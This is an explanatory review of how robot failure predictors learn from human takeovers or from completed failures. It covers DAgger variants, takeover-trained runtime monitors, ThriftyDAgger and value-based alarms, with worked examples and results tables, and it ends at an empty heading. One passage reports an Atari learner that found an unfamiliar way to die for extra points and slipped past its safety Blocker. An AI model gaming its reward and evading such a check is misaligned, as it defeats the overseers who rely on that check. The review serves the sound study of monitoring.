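# Learning to predict robot failures from human takeovers during deployment

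## How robots are supervised, taken over and monitored

A failure predictor is a model that estimates, while a robot is working, how likely the robot is to fail soon. When the estimate passes a set level, the robot stops or calls a person. Engineers train the model on examples of trouble, such as moments when a human supervisor took control. Many robots already produce these examples as they work, but researchers disagree about how good the examples are.

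*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a task on a real robot in which an arm with a two-fingered gripper picks up two gears and pushes each one onto its shaft. One camera films the workspace and another is mounted near the gripper. A policy, the learned model that turns what the robot senses into actions, sends the arm several commands a second. A person watches, holding a small desktop controller. If a gear sits crooked in the gripper, the person can take over, straighten it, and hand control back. This is called a takeover, or an "intervention" in many papers. A rollout is one attempt at the task, recorded step by step.

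### Imitation and its compounding errors

The arm's first policy is trained to copy human operators. An operator steers the arm through the task a number of times while a computer records the sensor readings (the state s) and the operator's command (the action a) at each step. Behaviour cloning then uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a neural network, the policy π_θ, to these pairs. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise the average of log π_θ(a | s) over the data, which makes the operator's recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy.

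Supervised learning assumes new inputs will resemble the training data, but a robot's own actions determine its next inputs. If a slightly wrong motion leaves the gear two millimetres off, the robot sees a view that no demonstration contained, so its next motion is more likely to be wrong as well. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound the effect of these errors in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy errs with probability ε on states that the expert visits, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is roughly because each of the T steps carries a chance ε of a first slip, after which the policy may go wrong on every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost, whereas errors that did not compound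 would add 0.1. The bound is a worst case, but on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. A policy first learns from expert demonstrations of the task. The policy then runs, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reached, including those with crooked gears. Those labels join the earlier data, a new policy learns from the whole set, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost now grows as uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best available policy on the states visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes control straight afterwards. If the expert can get the arm back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, but if a dropped gear rolls off the table, u can be as large as T,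 and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the improved bound depends on assumptions about the learning algorithm and the achievable error, and does not guarantee performance with finite data.

DAgger is also awkward for people because, in its plainest form, the expert moves the controls while the policy keeps driving, so the expert's commands have no effect. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that people need feedback from the machine to control it well, and that their labels get worse without it. Their human-gated version lets the policy run until the person judges that it has left the safe region. The person then takes sole control, steers back to safety, and returns control when ready. Only the steps under human control enter the training set.

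Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between parked vehicles. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels, then trained for five more epochs of about 2,000 labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than either DAgger or plain cloning. It depends on a person who can spot danger and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues ruled it out for settings where nobody can. *DeMaVLA* (2026) used the same scheme to collect corrections for a large model that folds clothes.

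At each takeover in the driving work, the software logged the policy's "doubt", a measure of disagreement among several copies of the network. Kelly and colleagues averaged the last quarter of those readings and used the result as a threshold for risky states. In 2018, then, they were already using takeovers to set a warning threshold, though not yet to train a failure predictor.

### Who decides when a person steps in

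Supervision is human-gated when a person watches throughout and decides when to take over. It is robot-gated when a monitor on the robot triggers a call for help because a score has crossed a threshold. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, represent the robot-gated case as a single switching time. The policy chooses every action before that time, and the expert chooses every action from then on. ThriftyDAgger, a widely used robot-gated method, triggers a call when several copies of the policy disagree, which is a sign of an unfamiliar state, or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low.

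The advantage of human gating is that a person is always watching the robot. Liu and colleagues chose it over robot gating for the gear task and three others to guarantee completion, and the human-robot team completed every task. They also listed the need for constant watching as one of the system's limitations. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, observe that full-time supervision largely limits such systems to one operator per robot.

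The operator's attention limits supervision more than the time spent controlling robots. Suppose each arm needs three minutes of human control per hour. Ten arms then need half an hour, which one operator can supply. Under human gating, though, that operator must also watch all ten arms for the rest of the hour, because there is no other way to tell which one is in trouble. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people cannot concentrate on many robots at once and that they tire. It considers a fleet of N independent robots that run one shared policy and are helped by M people, where N is much larger than M. Each person can assist only one robot at a time, so the system ranks the robots by urgency and assigns the next free person to the most urgent one. Hoque and colleagues ran this with 100 simulated robots, and with four physical arms and two remote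 operators. Yu and colleagues use a simpler queue, in which a warning adds a robot and an idle operator takes the earliest request.

A fleet of robots that share human supervisors depends on its monitor to call for help. If the monitor misses a failure, the robot gets no help, and a false alarm occupies a supervisor whom another robot may need.

### One deployment round

Robots that learn during use learn in rounds. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) describes a round in which the takeovers provide training data for both the policy and the predictor. For the gears, such a round works as follows.

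1. The current policy attempts the task again and again. In the opening round a person watches all of it, because the predictor has no takeovers to learn from yet. In later rounds the predictor calls the person.
2. The person looks, and takes over only if the situation seems to need it.
3. The computer stores every step as a state, an action, the next state and a flag. The flag is 1 where the person actively intervened and 0 elsewhere.
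4. The policy and the predictor both train again on the data from all rounds so far, and the new pair goes to work.

A call and a takeover are therefore separate events. If the predictor calls the operator about a gear that turns out to be seated properly, the operator leaves the arm alone and the flag stays at 0. The flag records only who had control, so using it to label failures also requires deciding which steps around the takeover count as bad.

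Rounds can overlap, as in the 2022 gear system, where one policy ran while its successor trained. In those experiments, Liu and colleagues ran three rounds, ending each once the number of human-controlled steps reached a third of that in the original demonstrations. Two measures track progress from round to round. The autonomous success rate is the share of rollouts that the policy completes without help, and the combined success rate is the share that the policy and its human helpers complete together.

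The predictor needs retraining because each new policy fails in its own ways. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) aims to avoid this retraining. Its monitor stays fixed while the policy changes. It tracks the output of a progress model, which estimates from video how much of the task is done.

### What a failure predictor estimates

Write Hₜ for the history of a rollout up to step t: everything the robot has sensed and done so far. Write F for the step at which the rollout would fail if the policy kept control, with F infinite if it would succeed. A failure predictor f with horizon h estimates

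f(Hₜ) ≈ P(t < F ≤ t + h | Hₜ),

the probability that failure arrives within the next h steps, given the history. The alarm sounds when f(Hₜ) reaches a threshold. In the gear system 15 actions take about two seconds, so h = 15 means a question about the next two seconds.

Published predictors use variations of this pattern. The navigation model in *LaND* (2020) takes the current observation and a planned sequence of actions, and returns a separate probability of disengagement, the navigation counterpart of a takeover, for each future step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) extends the horizon to the end of the rollout and predicts whether the policy would fail to finish within the time limit. Many systems output a score that isn't meant to be a probability, and their designers choose the threshold using scores from other rollouts.

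F describes what would happen if the policy kept control, which nobody can observe once a person takes over. F also depends on how failure is defined. Hoque and colleagues say a robot has failed when it reaches a state it cannot leave without a physical reset, while Yu and colleagues say it has failed when the task is unfinished at a time limit. A dropped gear fits the first definition and has a clear moment of failure. A gripper that keeps nudging its gear against the side of the shaft fails only at the time limit, long after an onlooker would have seen the problem.

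*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) defines errors per rollout. A miss is a failed rollout with no alarm before the failure. A false alarm is a successful rollout with at least one alarm. The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm before the failure. Suppose 20 of 100 gear insertions fail, and the alarm sounds before 16 of those failures and in 8 of the 80 successes. The true positive rate is 16/20, or 80%, with 4 misses, and the false alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. One alarm in three is still false, because successes outnumber failures four to one.

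Lowering the threshold catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but also causes more false alarms. Farid and colleagues make this tradeoff explicit by weighting the two errors, for instance 0.7 for a miss and 0.3 for a false alarm. Counting false alarms by rollout treats a rollout with one the same as a rollout with thirty, although the difference matters to anyone running a fleet. Yu and colleagues therefore also count, step by step, how often the detector raises no alarm before anything has gone wrong.

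Warning time is the gap between the alarm and the failure, and it determines whether an operator can still rescue the gear. Measuring it requires the moment of failure, which is hard to mark by hand. Li and colleagues instead record when the alarm first sounds in a failed rollout, as a fraction of the maximum rollout length, and assign 1 if it never sounds. This is easy to compute but doesn't measure warning time. An alarm at step 240 of 400 scores 0.6 whether the gear slipped at step 250 or at step 100. Their true positive rate also counts any alarm during a failed rollout, even one that sounds after the gear has hit the table, which would be a miss under the stricter definition used by Farid and colleagues.

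### Where the training signal comes from

A predictor can learn from human takeovers, as in the round described above. Liu and colleagues chose takeovers so that they could collect training examples without the robot having to fail outright.

A failure detector can learn from completed rollouts instead of human takeovers. The policy runs to the end, and each rollout is labeled a success or a failure. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) learns from the internal features of vision-language-action models during such rollouts. These models are large policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Foresight* (2026) and *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also use only outcome labels, which don't show when things went wrong.

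A monitor can also learn only what successful behaviour looks like, without failure labels. Römer and colleagues fit and calibrate theirs on a few successful rollouts, and Zhao and colleagues compare the policy's internal features with those from successful demonstrations. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, looks for inconsistent actions and stalled progress, again without failure data. The progress model that Li and colleagues use is similar in that it needs no failures from the deployed robot, though it was trained extensively on other tasks beforehand.

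Advocates of the three sources disagree about what a takeover indicates, since an operator may step in to prevent a failure, to save time, or because they are nervous. They also disagree about timing, because people react late to some errors and early to others, which shifts the labels. Another difficulty is that as policies improve, takeovers and failures become rare while successes accumulate. It is also unclear whether a predictor trained on past problems will recognise new kinds. When an alarm prompts a person to step in and save the equipment, researchers still have to decide whether the alarm was correct.

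## The case for treating takeovers as failure labels

A robot that works under supervision leaves a log of takeovers. In 2023, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built a monitor that turns this log into training labels for a failure predictor. The labels take no extra work, because the supervisor is already there. They mark trouble before anything breaks, because a competent supervisor steps in early. They also stay current as the robot's policy changes, because people react to the mistakes that the current policy makes. Researchers had already been working with parts of this idea for six years, first in video games and later on sidewalks and roads.

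### Forerunners in games and on the road

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a program could learn a task by trial and error without ever making certain errors. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. They trained programs on three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For the first four and a half hours of training, the game ran slowly while a person watched every frame. When the program proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and the program received a penalty. The computer stored each state and proposed action, labelled by whether the person had blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker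 then learned from these labels to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Under the scheme there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the ways of dying were more varied, the rate fell from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000. An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. Dying at the right moment let the learner replay part of the first level for extra points, and after 16 million frames it found a way to die in a corner of the screen that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Wrong labels had contributed a lot to this failure. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network, the average death rate fell twentyfold.

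They also worked out what such labels cost. Suppose a person needs t seconds to judge one observation, one observation in ρ shows a catastrophe, and the Blocker needs N examples of catastrophes. The human time required is then

C = t × ρ × N.

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours of watching. Once the learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would not scale to more complex games. But if a robot needs a supervisor anyway, the hours of watching are already paid for, and later researchers call takeover labels free in this sense.

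*LaND* argued for treating takeovers as failure labels using a small wheeled robot that drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. The person disengaged the robot's autonomy when it hit an obstacle, strayed into the street or a driveway, or was about to do either. The data covered 17.4 km and six hours of driving, with 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres. At every step, the robot used predictions from a model trained on this data to compare thousands of possible steering sequences, and chose one with a low total probability of disengagement.

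On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements with *LaND*, compared with 13.4 metres with a policy cloned from the same data and 2.0 with an earlier reinforcement learning method. The cloned policy's training set left out everything within two metres of a disengagement, whereas *LaND* learned from those moments. The researchers then drove the robot along another 1.3 km, trained the model further on the new data, and retested it on the same stretch. The average distance rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, although some of that gain may come from familiarity with the route. Distance driven is an indirect test of a failure predictor, since it also depends on how well the robot plans around the predictions.

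Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict disengagements using three months of data from BMW research vehicles. The training data came from sensor readings up to ten seconds before each disengagement. The network needed only the vehicle's state data and the number of objects the car had detected, so the method did not depend on how the driving software worked. It predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with an accuracy above 80%, two seconds earlier than comparable methods.

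The same group added camera images in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022). One model learned to recognise difficult scenes, such as crowded intersections, several seconds in advance. Another used the vehicle's state to catch fast changes, such as sudden braking or swerving, just before a failure. The system averaged the two failure probabilities. On 14 hours of driving, it predicted failures seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy and a 20% false positive rate. This means one uneventful sequence in five set off a warning, which is a lot for a system that runs all day. The labels also didn't come only from human takeovers, because a car's automatic safety measures can trigger a disengagement too.

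TUM's announcement, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, reports around 2,500 driver interventions in the study. On the cost of collecting training data, it quotes Kuhn as saying that whenever a critical situation arises on a test drive, "we end up with a new training example."

### From poor actions to failure labels

The gear-inserting system of 2022 used takeovers to improve the policy, and had no failure predictor. Liu and colleagues reasoned that people take over when they stop trusting the robot, so the robot's last few actions before a takeover are probably poor ones. They sorted the recorded steps into four classes: original demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, actions under human control, and robot actions just before a takeover. Each class c received a weight in training,

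w(c) = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the class's actual share of the data and P*(c) is the share the designers want it to have. If human control makes up 10% of the steps and the designers want 50%, each of those steps counts five times. Liu and colleagues did set the target for human control at 50%. They set the target for steps just before a takeover at zero, so the policy never learned to copy them. This pre-takeover window was 15 steps long, to match their operator's reaction time of about two seconds.

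They then tested whether the separate class helped. When they treated pre-takeover steps as ordinary robot actions for the policy to copy, the resulting policies succeeded less often on both simulated tasks. This is indirect evidence that those steps, as a group, contain mistakes, but it doesn't show that any particular rollout would have failed without the takeover.

The 2023 monitor reuses the same steps. Actions that were too poor for the policy to copy become failure examples, which train a classifier to recognise trouble. Liu and colleagues describe these labels as indicators of how the human assesses risk. They put "failure" in quotation marks when they introduce the idea, because the robot may not have failed yet.

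This matters most when supervision works well. In 2022 the human-robot team completed every task, so labelling the rollouts by outcome would have marked them all as successes, even though the robot had needed rescuing many times. Liu and colleagues blamed the lack of failures for the poor results of a rival method, offline reinforcement learning, which estimates from stored experience how much reward each action is likely to bring. They found that it struggled to learn useful values from rollouts that had all ended well. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the rewards they supplied already included a small penalty for the steps before a takeover.

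Collecting examples of real failures requires letting the robot fail. ThriftyDAgger, the robot-gated method described earlier, needs extra rollouts because it estimates risk from the policy's own successes and failures. This is tolerable when a failure only leaves a gear on the table, but Liu and colleagues argue that failures of deployed systems can be catastrophic, and that collecting them on purpose undermines the safety the monitor is supposed to provide. A takeover also has a time, which an outcome label lacks, so a takeover at second 40 of a one-minute rollout directs attention to the seconds just before it.

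Takeovers also reflect the failures of the policy that is running now. Suppose the first gear policy often grips the gear off-centre, and retraining fixes this but leaves the new policy pressing too hard against the shaft. Most takeovers in the next round will then be for pressing too hard. *LaND* accepts driving data from any controller but describes its own as ideal for collecting it, because the disengagements then come from that controller's own failures. Retraining the classifier after each round lets it learn from the current policy's failures, and *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) extends this practice to fleets of robots doing many tasks.

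### How the runtime monitor works

Liu and colleagues wanted earlier warnings than they would get from simply using the labels to train a classifier on the current camera image. Their monitor therefore simulates what the policy is about to do and checks the simulated states for trouble.

First, an encoder network compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the observation. The policy, the simulator and the failure classifier all use this embedding. Sharing it makes the simulation possible, because the policy can choose an action for a simulated embedding just as it does for a real one. The simulator doesn't have to generate camera images, which would be much slower.

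The simulator is a dynamics model: given recent embeddings and an action, it predicts the next embedding. Its predictions include an element of chance, because the same push may seat a gear or tip it over, and a model limited to one answer would tend to predict a blur of the two. Liu and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder (cVAE), a type of network that draws a vector of random numbers z and bases its prediction on z as well as on the state and action. They train it together with the policy by minimising the average of

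−log π(a | s) − log p(s′ | s, a, z) + KL( q(z | s′, s, a) ‖ p(z | s, a) ),

where s is the current embedding, a the action and s′ the embedding that came next.

The first term is the usual behaviour cloning loss. The second is small when the dynamics model assigns high probability to the actual next embedding. During training, z comes from a helper network q that has access to the next state, s′, which makes the prediction easier. During deployment, s′ hasn't happened yet, so z has to come from p, which uses only the current state and action. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Penalising it keeps q close to p, so that samples from p lead to realistic next states.

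While the robot works, the monitor samples a value of z, predicts the next embedding, gets the policy's action for it, and feeds both back into the dynamics model. It does this ten times to simulate one future, which covers about 1.3 seconds at the gear system's pace. The monitor simulates 200 futures, evaluates each one separately, and averages the results. Liu and colleagues explain on their project page that averaging makes the predictions less sensitive to noise, and steadier from one moment to the next, than a single simulated future would.

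The monitor first checks whether the robot is heading toward an unfamiliar state. It measures the distance from the predicted embeddings to the nearest embedding in the original human demonstrations. If the average distance over the simulated futures exceeds 0.06, the monitor treats the state as novel and calls a person. This check uses no takeover labels, so it covers situations that might lead to failure but that no takeover has yet marked.

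If the state is familiar enough, the failure classifier makes the prediction. It is an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from step to step, and its input is the history of states and actions. Liu and colleagues train it after the encoder, policy and dynamics model, keeping the embedding fixed. Most steps in the data are ordinary robot actions, so they balance the classes when sampling training examples.

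The classifier has three classes: normal robot operation, failure (the steps just before a takeover) and human control. A yes-or-no classifier would have to count the steps under human control as either normal or failures. Counting them as normal would give opposite labels to nearly identical images, because a crooked gear looks almost the same just before and just after a person takes over. If they counted as failures, the classifier would learn to raise an alarm even when the person's correction was going well. Liu and colleagues found that failures and human corrections often occur in similar states, and that giving human control its own class made the classifier more accurate.

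The monitor flags a state as a predicted failure when the average failure score over the simulated futures exceeds 0.6. Suppose the gear is slipping, and the classifier gives a failure probability of 0.9 in 120 of the 200 futures and 0.2 in the other 80. The average is 0.62, so the monitor flags the state. It calls a person only when it has flagged at least five of the last ten states, a rule meant to filter out brief false alarms. The rule also shortens the warning time, because the fifth flag comes at least four steps after the first, or about half a second at the gear system's pace, and the simulated futures reach only 1.3 seconds ahead.

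### Combined success over three rounds

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on four tasks with the same model of robot arm. Two tasks, fitting a square nut over a column and threading, were simulated. In the other two, a real arm packed coffee pods and assembled gears. Each task ran for three deployment rounds, the first under full human supervision.

The main comparison was with ThriftyDAgger. Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions consistent across the methods, so that neither could achieve a higher success rate just by getting more human help. The table gives the combined success rates in percent.

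| Task | Takeover-trained monitor, round 2 | Takeover-trained monitor, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 1 | ThriftyDAgger, round 2 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5 | 100.0 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2 | 98.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5 | 92.5 | 23.1 | 50.9 | 57.5 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0 | 82.9 | 44.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |

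By the third round, the takeover-trained monitor led on every task by 12 to 35 percentage points. Liu and colleagues summarise the hardware results as 40% higher success. That appears to be a relative figure, since the average gap on the two hardware tasks in round three is 24 percentage points.

They credit the simulated futures, which let the monitor request help sooner, and identify two weaknesses in ThriftyDAgger. First, it treats disagreement between copies of the policy as a warning, so it raises false alarms when the copies disagree only because the demonstrations contain several good ways of doing something, such as closing the gripper at different moments. Second, its estimate of success tended to rise as the task progressed, so a fixed threshold produced false alarms near the start, when the estimate was low, and missed failures near the end, when it was high.

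Some of the gap between the takeover-trained system and ThriftyDAgger may reflect a better policy rather than a better monitor. Full supervision in round one gave the takeover-trained system a set of human corrections that ThriftyDAgger didn't have, because ThriftyDAgger requested help selectively from the start. Corrections train the policy as well as the classifier, so the two systems differed in both by round three.

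On the simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues also ran two other monitors, PATO and MoMaRT, on the deployment data from their own method, which removes much of the problem with unequal data. PATO looks for uncertainty in the policy and in predicted futures, and MoMaRT flags images that a network reconstructs badly. The takeover-trained monitor still scored higher than both. In round three it reached 100.0% on nut assembly, against 87.5% for PATO and 70.0% for MoMaRT. On threading, the figures were 98.7%, 78.1% and 80.0%.

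None of these comparisons isolates the value of the takeover labels, because the monitor trained on them also differs from the other methods in its simulated futures and its combination of two checks. A sharper test would keep the design and replace only the takeover labels with labels from completed failures. The better results do show that takeovers are good enough to train a useful monitor. Its alarms also matched the timing of human takeovers more closely than those of the other three methods did.

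The robot did worse on the gear task without constant watching. Even in round three, about one rollout in six failed although a person was available to help, whereas constant watching had brought the human-robot team to 100% success on a similar gear task in 2022. Some of those failures may be rescues that went wrong. But if the monitor doesn't alert the person, there is no takeover, and in the scheme as Liu and colleagues describe it, the steps that led to the failure would be labelled as ordinary robot operation in the next round's data. The labels are most dependable in round one, when a person watches everything and the method has not yet saved any human attention.

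Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only one person took part in each task. The classifier therefore learned one operator's judgment of danger, and a more cautious or more patient operator might have produced a different monitor. They also chose slow tasks in which a person could easily correct mistakes by remote control. A crooked gear stays as it is while the operator looks up and takes the controller, but a robot that catches moving objects or walks on uneven ground might become impossible to recover within the same 1.3 seconds.

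### Takeover flags on a sandwich station

Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, report newer evidence from Chef Robotics. Their two-armed robot assembles sandwiches from six ingredients in a fixed order. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, and a separate small network checks for mistakes using the last eight seconds of camera images and joint positions. A fleet would produce more failures than a person could review and label by hand, but the station's software already recorded which frames were under operator control. Sa and colleagues labelled each unbroken run of these frames as a mistake, moving its start 1.5 seconds earlier to allow for the operator's reaction time.

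Sa and colleagues collected 134 rollouts with 333 takeovers and set 24 rollouts aside for testing. They trained one version of the network only on mistakes that people had marked by hand, and another on both those mistakes and takeovers. They then compared the two at thresholds where each wrongly flagged 5% of normal frames.

With the takeover labels, the detector's average precision rose from 0.38 to 0.82, where 1 means it ranks every bad frame above every good one. The share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%, and the median warning time before the takeover doubled from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. Sa and colleagues trained 48 configurations with takeover labels and six without, and the worst of the 48 had a higher average precision than the best of the six.

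The gain should be discounted somewhat, because the test labels also came from takeovers. Sa and colleagues point out that most of their scores therefore measure agreement with where the operator intervened, rather than with an independent record of failures. The takeover labels used for training also came from the same batch of rollouts as the test, which would help the network trained on them even if hand labels were just as good. All the data come from one task on one station, and Sa and colleagues did not compare their network with anyone else's failure detector.

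They make an exception for the warning times, because the takeover flag records when the operator took control. An alert 2.4 seconds before that is useful to an operator who is watching several stations and has to turn to the right one, but it may still come too late to prevent the mistake. Sa and colleagues note that the network's predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, so the robot may already have left out the lettuce by the time of the alert.

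## The case for learning from completed failures

When a robot finishes an attempt, anyone can check whether the gear ended up on its shaft. A model trained on takeover labels learns instead from the operator's opinion that the robot would have failed without help. The operator may usually be right, but the takeover ends the attempt, so no one can check whether the robot would have succeeded.

Suppose a policy often lifts gears at a slight tilt and, left alone, gets seven of every ten tilted gears onto the shaft. A predictor trained on takeovers would learn that a tilt always ends in failure if a nervous operator took over every time, or that a tilt is harmless if a patient operator never did. If the rollouts run to the end, the predictor trains on seven successes for every three failures and can learn that a tilt leads to failure about 30% of the time.

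*Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) reports that people told to stop a robot before it fails tend to act too early or too late. They stop good rollouts because the robot's body moves in unfamiliar ways, and they miss failures that develop too quickly. Gokmen and colleagues give no figures for this, but they had supervised thousands of rollouts.

Outcome labels also need less judgment from the designer. Agia defines failure as not completing the task within the time limit, so nobody has to specify what failure looks like at each step of each task. The predictor must still identify which moments made failure likely.

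The value function, a standard tool in reinforcement learning, estimates how much reward a policy will collect from a given point onward. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) prove that the success predictor with the lowest average squared error is a value function. Let Y be 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let g(Hₜ) be the success probability predicted from the history at step t. The prediction that minimises the average of (g(Hₜ) − Y)² is the policy's true chance of success from that point. This is also the policy's value function when success earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any, so methods for learning value functions can train failure predictors.

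### ThriftyDAgger's estimate of risk

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, used a value function to decide when a robot should call for help. They argued that checking for unfamiliar states isn't enough, because a robot can fail in a familiar place that demands precision, such as the moment before a ring goes over a cylinder. They therefore added a risk estimate based on a Q-function, which assigns a value to an action a taken in a state s. Here the value is the discounted probability that the robot reaches the goal if it takes that action and then follows its policy π. It obeys a Bellman equation, which ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

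Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a goal state, and otherwise Q(s, a) = γ E[ Q(s′, π(s′)) ].

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over what might happen, and the discount factor γ is just below 1. The risk is 1 − Q(s, π(s)).

Take a rollout with five states and γ = 0.9. One robot always succeeds. Another jams the ring for good in half of its attempts, when it moves on from the aligning state. Working backwards from the goal gives these values:

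| State | Q, reliable robot | Risk, reliable robot | Risk, robot that jams half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Grasping | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Lifting | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Aligning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Ring in place | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the second robot, the aligning state has Q = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45, and each earlier state has 0.9 times the value of the one after it. The risk therefore reflects the danger of jamming from the first step. But it falls from 0.67 to 0.55 over four states, even though the chance of failure is 50% in all of them, only because the robot is getting closer to the goal.

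Hoque and colleagues train a network on recorded steps to minimize the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the right-hand side of the equation. They include steps under human control but don't count the takeover as a failure. When a human action leads to s′, the training target uses the action that the robot's policy would choose in s′. In principle, this keeps a skilled rescue from inflating the estimate of what the robot can do alone, but the network may have to estimate Q for robot actions in states where the data include only human actions.

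The supervisor sets the alarm by choosing a budget α, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. The risk threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the risk over all states the robot has visited. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, the 100 riskiest exceed it. The same calculation sets the threshold for novelty, measured as the disagreement between copies of the policy. Control returns to the robot when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median.

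In a simulated ring task with a 1% budget, the robot called for help on 1.15% of steps because of novelty and 0.79% because of risk. Together these come to almost twice the budget, because each test gets the whole 1%. The risk threshold is also relative. It flags the riskiest 1% of states whether they lead to failure nine times in ten or once in a hundred, so it reflects the supervisor's available time more than the robot's chance of failing.

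After training, the policy threaded the ring in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 for the human-gated HG-DAgger. Dropping either the risk test or the novelty test reduced this to 49. When Hoque and colleagues let a person respond to the robot's requests for help, the full system completed all 20 rollouts, the version with only the novelty test completed 18, and the version with only the risk test completed 12. Twenty rollouts is a small sample, but the risk estimate was clearly the weaker alarm in this comparison. Li and colleagues later tested the combined alarm on simulated rollouts with known outcomes, and their progress-based monitor reached a higher peak accuracy on all four tasks.

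### Nine thousand attempts at a door

Gokmen and colleagues tested an outcome-trained alarm on far more real data. Their mobile robots opened latched doors to more than 50 meeting rooms in four Alphabet buildings. Over several months, more than 100 successive policies made about 9,000 attempts under full supervision, and people labelled each attempt a success or a failure at the end. The researchers trained a policy and a value estimate together in one network. About 2,900 human demonstrations were the policy's only training data, and the value estimate also learned from the attempts.

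The training target for the value of a state is

G(s) = γ^Δ r,

where r is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and Δ is the distance from that state to the end of the rollout. The robot stops and asks for help when the value stays below −0.15 for 20 frames, or two seconds.

When failure is scored as −1, the discount limits how early the alarm can sound. Early in a rollout, both outcomes are far away, so the value is near zero and the alarm stays silent, whereas ThriftyDAgger's risk is highest then. If the chance of failure is p and both outcomes are the same distance Δ away, the value is γ^Δ(1 − 2p), and the alarm sounds when it falls below −0.15. At the very end of the rollout, this happens once p exceeds 57.5%. Earlier, where γ^Δ is 0.3, p has to exceed 75%. Where γ^Δ is below 0.15, the alarm can't sound even if failure is certain.

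Gokmen and colleagues tried measuring Δ in time, in robot movement and in how much the camera image changed. Image change worked best, perhaps because a time-based target requires different values for the nearly identical frames that a stuck robot produces. On more than 2,000 held-out rollouts, the image-change version caught 81% of failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. A plain classifier, trained by giving every frame the label of its rollout, caught 74% of failures, and 73% of its alarms were correct. Gokmen and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold on the same rollouts, which would inflate the result slightly.

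They also mislabel the share of alarms that were false, 14%, as the share of successful rollouts that set off a false alarm. Their reported accuracy of 89% implies that about a third of the test rollouts failed and that about 7% of the successes set off an alarm. Their deployed policy succeeded 85% of the time. At the same error rates, 100 of its rollouts would produce about 12 correct alarms and 6 false ones, so one alarm in three would be false.

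The value estimate also lags behind the policy, because it learns from rollouts of older policies. Gokmen and colleagues assume that each policy is strictly better than the last, which makes the old values a lower bound on the new ones. Under that assumption, the alarm becomes too cautious as the robot improves. If a new policy is worse in some situation, the bound fails and the alarm may miss the problem.

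### Value functions in the age of large policies

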